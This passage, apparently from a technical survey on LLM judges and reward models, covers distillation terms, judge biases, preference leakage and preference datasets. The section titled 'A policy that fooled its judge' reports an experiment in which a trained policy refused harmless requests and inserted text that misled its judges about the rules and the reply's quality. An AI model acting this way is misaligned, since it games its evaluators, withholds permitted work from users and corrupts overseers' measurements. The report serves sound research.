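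This change should rarely affect a judge that reads two answers and returns one verdict, because there is no earlier conversation to alter. The filters that block suspected extraction are more likely to affect it. Anthropic puts their false alarm rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a run of 51,200 verdicts would lose about 51. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that customers can pay for a legitimate request that gets no answer.

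However, the 0.1% figure may be too low for judging. In February, Anthropic listed very high request volume, a narrow focus and repetitive prompts as signs of distillation. A legitimate evaluation that sends the same rubric with thousands of different answers has all three.

### What the terms allow

Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, customers may not use output "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". The terms exempt models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the developer doesn't distribute or sell them. A later OpenAI services agreement keeps the ban "except for a Permitted Exception", so a developer needs to check how that agreement defines the term.

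A scalar reward model looks like a classifier because it takes in text and returns a number. Xu and colleagues explicitly trained their pairwise version to classify which answer people preferred. A generative reward model is less clearly a classifier, because it also writes critiques. But the exception depends on a model's purpose and distribution as well as its design.

Suppose a company has GPT-6.2 Astra label 50,000 pairs and trains a scalar reward model on them. If the company uses the reward model only to sort its own documents by quality, the exception probably covers this use. If it publishes the model, the exception no longer applies, and the company would have to argue that a reward model doesn't compete with OpenAI's products. If it uses the reward model to train a general chatbot, the exception covers the reward model at most. The chatbot isn't a classifier, it competes with ChatGPT,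 and OpenAI's output influenced its training. The company could argue that the labels affected the chatbot only indirectly, but that would be risky because the clause covers using output "to develop" competing models.

Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, forbid customers to use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The clause has no exception for classifiers. The same wording appears on Anthropic's own site in its *K12 terms*, which apply to schools. The clause also forbids helping anyone else to do so, which could matter to a developer who publishes a dataset of Claude's verdicts. Customers own Claude's outputs, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, but owning Claude's verdicts does not give them the right to train a competing model on them.

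Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". This ban was still in force in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

Providers have seldom enforced these clauses against small developers. UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels have been public since 2023, and Interconnects reported in February 2026 that no smaller model builder had faced action. Academics worried about the terms in 2022 and 2023 but have mostly stopped since. This record is somewhat reassuring for a university group, but less so for a company whose main product would depend on the provider's continued tolerance.

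### Measuring a model and training one

A judge can evaluate a model without helping to train it. If a university group has Claude grade ten finished chatbots and publishes the ranking, the group isn't building a competitor, so none of the three clauses seems to forbid this use.

The distinction is less clear inside a company that makes chatbots. Suppose it has Claude grade twenty versions of its own chatbot and releases the best one. The company has used Claude's grades to choose which version customers get, without changing any version's parameters. Anthropic's and Google's clauses cover using the service to build or develop a competitor, and choosing between versions is a normal part of development. If the company also trains the chatbot on the answers Claude graded highest, it is clearly using Claude for training, even if its engineers call that step evaluation.

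Providers can't easily tell these uses apart either, because the same prompt and rubric work for both. Volume gives some indication, since a training run needs far more verdicts than a test.

Developers can avoid the problem by using one judge for training and another for evaluation, as Xu and colleagues did. They used verdicts from DeepSeek-R1, whose licence permits training on its outputs, during training, and used OpenAI's models only to grade the finished policies.

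### Regional limits, retired versions and silent changes

Some developers can't use a closed judge even for measurement. In February 2026 Anthropic offered no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Anthropic's rules therefore bar a laboratory in Beijing from repeating Sun and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.8.

Companies also retire closed judges. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its service in February 2026, a year after releasing it. That model was the most accurate prompted judge in Fein and colleagues' test on Reddit stories, and researchers can no longer use it through Anthropic's service to judge new ones. Switching to a newer judge makes old and new scores hard to compare. If a chatbot won 40% of comparisons last year and its successor wins 45% with a different judge, the gain may come from a better chatbot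 or from the change of judge. If the developer kept last year's answers, it can find out by having the new judge grade them.

A judge can also change without notice. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI advised US companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the collected data less valuable. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation could then receive worse verdicts without knowing it. This was only a recommendation, and most of the measures Anthropic announced in October block a request or return an error, which a developer can see.

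Developers can watch for unannounced changes to the judge by sending it the same few hundred pairs at regular intervals. Some verdicts will differ even if the judge hasn't changed, as 6% to 9% did in Sun and colleagues' repeat runs, so only a clearly larger share would suggest that it had.

### Open-weight judges

Developers who download a model's parameters, or weights, can keep the same judge for as long as they like. No provider can retire that copy or change its answers, and developers don't need an account in a permitted country to use it. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap is now small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about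 six months behind. Brand and Lambert also gave six months for Ergo on a podcast in early December, and said that Chinese models had usually been four to six months behind, depending on the measure.

A three-month lag is unlikely to rule out an open model as a judge. It would put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with the closed models of early September, which were newer than the best judges in Sun and colleagues' test, which used May prices. But Raschka's estimate is based on general benchmarks, and general ability doesn't determine how well a model judges, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's uneven results on RewardBench 2 showed. Developers should therefore test an open judge on the kind of preference pairs they use before relying on it.

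Being able to download a model doesn't always bring the right to train on its outputs. The licences differ:

| Model | Licence | Training other models on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | allowed, and DeepSeek says so explicitly |
| Qwen3, gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0 | no restriction in the licence |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Meta's own | forbidden, except to improve Llama 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Meta's own | allowed, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" |

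DeepSeek thus permits the kind of use for which Anthropic denounced it. Newer models may have other conditions, so a company should read the licence of each version it adopts. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, released in 2025, required the largest commercial users to display the model's name. A company that uses human preference data under a permissive licence, such as HelpSteer3, has no judge's terms to comply with.

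Hardware is a bigger obstacle for small developers. Wang, Xi and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on one GPU, but the strongest open models are many times larger. Most developers would have to pay a hosting company to run them. The host can also withdraw a model, but the developer can then run the same weights elsewhere.

The best open judge also comes from Moonshot, one of the companies named in the US advisory. According to the Chinese statement that CSET translated, the United States has threatened sanctions over distillation. These could make it harder for American companies to use Moonshot's later models or buy hosting for them. Ergo would be the obvious substitute, though it would add about three months of lag.

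## How a judge's errors pass into the models it trains

Training can turn a judge's repeated mistakes into a policy's habits. For example, a policy may learn to add unnecessary headings because the judge gives higher scores to answers that have them. If the same judge then evaluates the policy, it counts the headings as an improvement.

### Judges that favour models trained on their own answers

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect for judges related to the model that wrote a policy's training data. They consider three kinds of relatedness between this teacher and the judge:

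- The teacher and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The main experiment tested the first kind. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues trained copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, to imitate each teacher's answers. The teachers then compared the resulting students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. On AlpacaEval 2.0, two of the Mistral students got these win rates against each other:

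| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge declared its own student the winner. To calculate the leakage score, Li and colleagues take each student's win rate from its own teacher and see how far it exceeds the average of the two judges' figures:

- GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and its own teacher's figure is 9.15 points higher, an excess of 9.15 / 45.95 = 19.9%.
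- Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and its own teacher's figure is also 9.15 points higher, an excess of 9.15 / 54.05 = 16.9%.

The leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. For evenly matched students, it is about equal to the number of percentage points by which the judges disagree, here 18.3. The next table shows the scores averaged over both tests, including later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

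| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero could mean that both judges are fair or that they share a bias, and a high score doesn't show which judge is biased. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against their verdicts, Gemini favoured its student most and Llama least.

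Leakage also occurred when the teacher and judge were different but related models. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged, and to 2.8% with the more distantly related GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score fell less, to between 19% and 22%, when a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new student. A model trained on an open model's answers may therefore pick up the preferences of a judge that its developer has never used.

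Training on a judge's labels caused much less leakage than training on its answers. Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written answers, then used direct preference optimisation on pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had labelled, and measured a leakage score of 5.2%. A student can pick up the judge's whole style from its answers, whereas a label only picks one of two existing answers. This result is reassuring for developers who use a judge only to label pairs, but it comes from one student model and a fixed set of pairs. The study did not test a policy that receives live scores, which can keep moving towards whatever the judge scores highly.

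The judges didn't seem to identify their students' answers reliably. When asked whether an answer came from a model trained on their data, they were right 41% to 53% of the time. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers did differ detectably. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics.

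### Gains that people would not see

Using one judge for both training and evaluation makes it impossible to separate real improvement from a better fit to the judge's preferences. Suppose a policy has a 50% win rate against a rival before training, according to both people and the judge. Training improves the content of its answers, which raises its win rate by 3 points with both, and teaches it a style that adds another 7 points with the judge only. Its win rate is then 60% according to the judge but 53% according to people. Adding test questions would make the judge's estimate more precise but would not close this gap.

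The gains from UltraFeedback are open to this doubt because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and graded most of the contests. Public rankings may have the same problem. Li and colleagues compared rankings for three sizes of Vicuna, a chatbot distilled from OpenAI's models. On average, the three models ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three closely related models.

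Telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce its bias. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its related student than it wrongly favoured the other model, judged against human labels. The difference was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a warning against favouritism. Estimating the bias from similar human-labelled pairs and correcting for it reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

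### Measuring position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's preference for an answer because of its place in the order. Researchers detect it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its verdict when the order changes. Researchers measure position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. If a judge flips on 30 of 100 pairs, favouring the first answer in 15 of them and the second in the other 15, its flip rate is 30% and its position bias is zero.

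Flips are still common. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, reports an average flip rate of 31.4% for eight judges, and 24.4% for the steadiest. Position bias varies much more from judge to judge. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges and measured a bias of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. Repeating a question doesn't reveal this bias, since Qwen3-8B gave almost the same verdicts each time.

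Position bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot answers. When Haiku compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with their order on 908 pairs, and on 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Developers therefore need to measure the bias on their own task.

Most flips occur when the answers are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), Brocai and Becker had judges rank school texts by how easy they were to read. After a swap, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, yet their final rankings matched the teachers' ranking about equally well. Gemma was much steadier on pairs that the teachers had ranked far apart, and those pairs largely determine the overall order.

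Close pairs probably matter more in training, because a policy's answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and a consistent bias on these pairs pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

To measure length bias, Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that the strong length bias of 2023's judges has mostly disappeared. But longer answers are often better, so even an accurate judge should show some correlation, and values this close to zero are a reason for caution. RM-Bench tests for length bias more directly, by varying an answer's length and formatting while keeping its facts the same.

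Self-preference is harder to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win, so researchers need an independent standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the combined verdict of three other models, which agreed with people on 74 of 100 test pairs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in writing style by having judges score selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When selections were labeled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, even when the labels were false. Hiding the author's name therefore removes one source of bias, but it can't remove preference leakage, which works through the text itself.

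### What swapping the order and adding judges leave behind

Judging each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts cancels most position bias. If the judge's preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. Swapping doesn't reduce bias toward length or style, because these stay the same in either position.

Averaging several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the standard was the majority view of 100 people per item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated:

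effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The panel was also worth only two independent votes on RewardBench pairs, so the problem isn't limited to this kind of task. A panel can reduce the effect of one judge's bias towards its own student, but not the effect of an error that all the judges share.

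### A policy that fooled its judge and the judge's teacher

Shared errors had a striking effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges, which used prompts without checkable answers. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 examples that gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, had scored from 0 to 9. The judges then trained three small chatbots, which gpt-oss-120b graded on 1,000 new prompts.

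The judges without reasoning produced ordinary over-optimisation. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a drift penalty. Giving a judge criteria written by gpt-oss-120b made it more accurate but did not stop the over-optimisation.

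With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Training had succeeded by the usual test, which is evaluation by an independent, stronger judge.

Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the highest-scoring policy, built from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the answers had not become better. The policy consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on habits that lead to success. It then added text that misled the judge about what the rules allowed and how good the reply was. Even after the researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target this behaviour, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect it.

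The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 gave the policy 89.6% on the creative writing part of ArenaHardV2, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, learned a similar kind of deception and scored 86.2% on the test's hard prompts, close to OpenAI o3's 86.8%. The policies built from the two Qwen models scored lower on ArenaHardV2.

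A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its skills by imitating its reasoning, since gpt-oss-120b did mark down policies trained with judges that had skipped that step. A developer can detect that a policy is exploiting its judge's errors by scoring it with a second judge, but only if the second judge doesn't make the same errors. People reading a sample of the answers would notice at once that the policy had stopped doing its tasks.

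### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers can correct a judge's measurements using a smaller number of human labels. Suppose a judge approves 70% of a chatbot's answers to 10,000 questions. On another 200 of the chatbot's answers that people also checked, the judge approves 72% and people approve 78%. The judge is 6 points too strict, so the corrected estimate is 76%. This removes the judge's bias on average, but a correction based on 200 answers is imprecise.

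Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much this approach can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the number of true labels needed for a given precision falls at most to this fraction of the original number:

1 − ρ²

They then showed that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

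Take a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, for which a developer would need 1,000 true labels without a judge. The formula gives these results for three judges:

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Agreement with the truth | True labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 80% | 625 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 735 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 268 |

The first two judges are only as accurate as the model, and they save 375 and 265 labels. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 80% of the time but would save no labels. The third judge makes a quarter as many errors as the model, so the limit of one half doesn't apply.

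The proof assumes that every verdict is a yes or a no, that the developer picks the answers to label at random, and that the final estimate must be unbiased. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for one standard correction method. The comparison also makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If checking is much easier, as it is for some proofs and programs, an otherwise weaker model may judge accurately enough to save more labelling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gets around the limit by using knowledge of the judge's error rates in the estimate, which helps only if that knowledge is right.

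In comparisons between chatbots, success means winning, so a new model that wins 55% of its comparisons doesn't meet the theorem's condition if the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. The saving may still be small. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the saving never reached half. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

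Skipping the correction can rank a worse model above a better one, which is a more serious problem than lost precision. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 10 more. Graded by the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because each model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

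The theorem is about measurement, so a company still needs roughly the usual number of human labels to find out how good its newest chatbot is. It doesn't show that a weak judge is useless for training. Training needs verdicts that improve the policy on balance, even if they don't give an unbiased estimate of its quality. Lee and colleagues improved a policy with a judge that was no stronger than the policy.

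### Seeing the same qualities and weighing them differently

A judge can also describe two answers correctly and still choose the one that people like less. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate how a judge perceives individual qualities from how much priority it gives them. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers and had 21 judges choose the better answer in each. The judges also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

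Judges that disagreed about which answer was better often agreed about the answers' attributes. Cao and colleagues excluded two judges with severe position bias and found that when any two of the remaining judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 8 judges preferred one answer and 11 the other. All 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found answer A more insightful. Seven people who judged 21 disputed pairs also agreed more often about the attributes (92.8%) than about the winner (57.6%).

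Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A reward model trained on its labels would probably learn that priority, and neither swapping the order of the responses nor checking the judge's factual claims would reveal a mistake.

As a remedy, Cao and colleagues keep the judge's verdicts on individual attributes and learn new weights for them from labels that reflect the desired standard. This raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain comes from RM-Bench pairs, because their style differences make the right answer easy to predict. Without those pairs, the gain was 4.0 points. With 256 labels per data source, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges they tried, but with all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three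 of them.

When two judges chose different winners, they agreed least on the attributes where errors do the most harm. They agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. Reweighting the attributes can't correct a judge that is wrong about the facts. The method also takes a lot of computation during training, since comparing 87 attributes in both orders requires 174 calls per pair of answers. A version with six attributes needs 12 calls, and it matched or beat a prompt that listed the same six as criteria.

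## HelpSteer3 and Skywork-Reward-V2: better preference data for Bradley-Terry models

Developers can keep a judge's errors out of a reward model by having people label the preference pairs, but this helps only if a Bradley-Terry model can make good use of better labels. Bradley-Terry models' low scores in 2024 could have come from their design, which reduces each answer to one number, or from the preference pairs they were trained on. In 2025, NVIDIA and Skywork AI each kept the design and changed the pairs.

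### Who labelled HelpSteer3-Preference

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs of answers labeled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. General chat makes up 46% of the pairs, code 22%, languages other than English 20%, and science and engineering 12%. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science pairs, work experience in software for the code pairs, and fluency for the multilingual ones. Seventeen models wrote the answers, mostly to real users' prompts.

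Three to five people judged each pair independently. Each person rated one answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and gave a short reason. They could use a search engine but not a language model.

For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest together and dropped the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart. If four people rated a pair 1, 2, 3 and −2, where positive numbers favour the second answer, they would drop the −2 and average the other three to get 2, which labels the second answer "better". The published dataset includes pairs whose average rounds to zero, but the researchers did not train on them.

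The annotators' agreement was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of this agreement probably comes from the filtering. When *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied similar rules to an earlier dataset, agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The high figure therefore applies to pairs people agree about, and a reward model trained on them learns little about contested ones.

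HelpSteer3's CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use the data commercially if they give credit. Many of the prompts came from conversations with ChatGPT, so the researchers had other models rewrite ChatGPT's earlier turns to allow this licence. They also signed an agreement with Mistral to release the answers of two of its models. UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, by contrast, are subject to OpenAI's restriction on using its models' output to build competing models.

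### Weighting each pair by the strength of preference

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strongly people preferred an answer. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplies it by the strength m:

loss = −m × ln P(preferred answer over rejected answer)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 0.5, P is 0.82 and the ordinary loss is 0.20. If annotators marked the preferred answer "much better", the scaled loss is 0.60, and the pair's effect on the gap triples from 0.18 to 0.55. Training on the pair three times would have about the same effect. The scaling also triples the effect of a wrong label marked "much better".

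Meta's researchers introduced the margin loss for Llama 2, and Cui and colleagues used it for UltraFeedback. It trains the reward model to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores well beyond a set margin, which the scaled loss doesn't have.

In Wang and colleagues' 2024 test, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7% on RewardBench, and the models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5%. All three started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and were trained on the same 6,766 pairs. The gain is small and comes from a single benchmark.

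### HelpSteer3 against other datasets

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the scaled loss, changing only the pairs:

| Training pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, all English subsets | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
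| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6 | 64.9 |

HelpSteer3 claims an improvement of about ten points over earlier reward models, to 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. Two different models achieved these scores, and many of the earlier reward models had weaker starting models. With the same starting model, HelpSteer3 beats HelpSteer2-Preference by 5.1 points on each test if one picks the best subset of HelpSteer3 for each. With all of HelpSteer3, the lead is 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 0.3 on JudgeBench.

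The starting model matters a good deal. The model trained here on the old Skywork pairs scored 73.6% on RM-Bench, while Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same version of the pairs, scored 64.7%.

The annotators' priorities also mattered. Length affected the multilingual model, trained on about 8,000 pairs, much less than the English one. Both picked a concise right answer over a concise wrong one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual one. Annotators of the code pairs were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A model trained only on those pairs scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where only correctness counts.

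Wang and colleagues also trained policies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 62.4% on Arena-Hard before training. Training with the English reward model raised this to 87.0%. The multilingual one raised it to only 69.8%, although it scored higher on RM-Bench. A policy trained with an older NVIDIA reward model reached 80.7%, even though that reward model scored only 70.7% on RM-Bench. The reward models weren't the only difference between the runs, because the English run was longer than the other two and each run used its own prompts. Arena-Hard's grader may also favor long answers, which the multilingual reward model is less likely to score highly.

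### The same labels in a generative reward model

The researchers then used HelpSteer3 to train generative reward models, with reinforcement learning similar to DeepSeek-GRM's. Their first attempt started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as the Bradley-Terry models had, and it failed. They switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that NVIDIA had derived from the same Llama and trained to reason. All the models in this table learned from the full dataset:

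| Design | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Generative | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Generative | Nemotron 49B (reasoning) | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Generative, 32 votes | Nemotron 49B (reasoning) | 84.0 | 78.6 |

When both designs started from the same model, the Bradley-Terry design scored 6.0 points higher on RM-Bench and 15.5 points higher on JudgeBench. The generative design won only when it started from a reasoning model instead. Nobody trained a Bradley-Terry model from that reasoning model, so we can't tell from the table how much of the generative design's 4.2-point lead on RM-Bench comes from writing critiques and how much from a better starting model.

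The lead came entirely from mathematics and code, where accuracy rose by about nine points in each. The two designs were level in chat, and the Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead in safety. The gains in mathematics and code could come from the starting model's extra training in reasoning, or from writing out the reasoning before a verdict.

The earlier dataset gave a similar result when the models compared shared the same base. In 2024 Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to imitate the annotators' written reasons before giving its verdict, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench. When trained to give only the verdict, it scored 90.0%, below the scaled Bradley-Terry model's 92.7%. However, that test trained the judge by imitation, and reinforcement learning has usually produced better generative judges.

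Training the Bradley-Terry model took 30 node-hours, on nodes of eight H100 GPUs, while training the generative model took 3,264. The generative model also uses more than 100 times as much computation for each judgment, so the researchers called generative models much less practical for training policies.

### How people guided the labelling of 26 million pairs

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Skywork AI worked at a far larger scale, gathering 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models, and many of the labels were unreliable, so the team aimed to work out which labels to trust.

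The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and ran through eight rounds of these steps:

1. People checked a small "gold" set of pairs.
2. The team trained a Bradley-Terry model on "silver" pairs, which LLM judges had labelled, and tested it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, the team searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs. It retrieved eight if the reward model had chosen wrongly, and fewer the more confident the model was in the right answer (four at 60%, one at 90%).
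4. Several LLM judges labelled the retrieved pairs. Their prompts included up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels.

The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human work. The team trained another reward model only on gold pairs, and kept an existing label if this gold model and either the best first-stage reward model or the LLM judges agreed with it. This left 26 million pairs. The team also trained an experimental reward model that used discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

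When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of its reversals. With an older Skywork reward model as the filter, they agreed with 69% and 57%, respectively. So the filter needed a good reward model to begin with.

### Results from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

All the Skywork-Reward-V2 models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The last column averages seven benchmarks, and the last row is the best earlier open reward model:

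| Starting model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 81.6 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.3 | 76.3 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reversed pairs | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
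| INF-ORM, Llama-3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model beats a 70-billion-parameter one on average, which is strong evidence that the preference pairs had been limiting Bradley-Terry models. But the pairs aren't the only limit. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are the same size and learned from the same data, yet they differ by ten points on RM-Bench, and the paper doesn't explain why.

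Better data also helped less on problems that require reasoning. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version beat OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort on knowledge, 76.6% to 67.5%, but lost on reasoning, 75.5% to 89.8%, and on coding, 78.6% to 100%.

These reward models also trained better policies. The Skywork team fine-tuned a base Llama-3.1-8B, which then averaged 33.2 on four chat tests. Reinforcement learning with an old 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model lowered this to 31.6, while the new Llama-based one raised it to 40.9. Across four reward models, more accurate models always trained better policies, and the order was the same for policies built from Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy predicted usefulness better here than in Shang and colleagues' study, possibly because these reward models shared a design and differed widely in accuracy.

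### What the curation contributed

In a test on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the team's starting model. Training on only 290,000 curated pairs was enough to outperform the 70-billion-parameter model.

The team also compared ways of curating the pairs in the first round. Filtering with LLM judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar gold pairs added 0.9 points compared with judging without them. The team concluded that human curation was crucial.

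Another of its experiments complicates that conclusion. The same annotators worked under three sets of conditions:

| Curation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| People see only the conversation and answers | 71.4 |
| People also see guidelines that LLMs wrote for each pair | 72.1 |
| People also use search engines and frontier LLMs | 74.2 |

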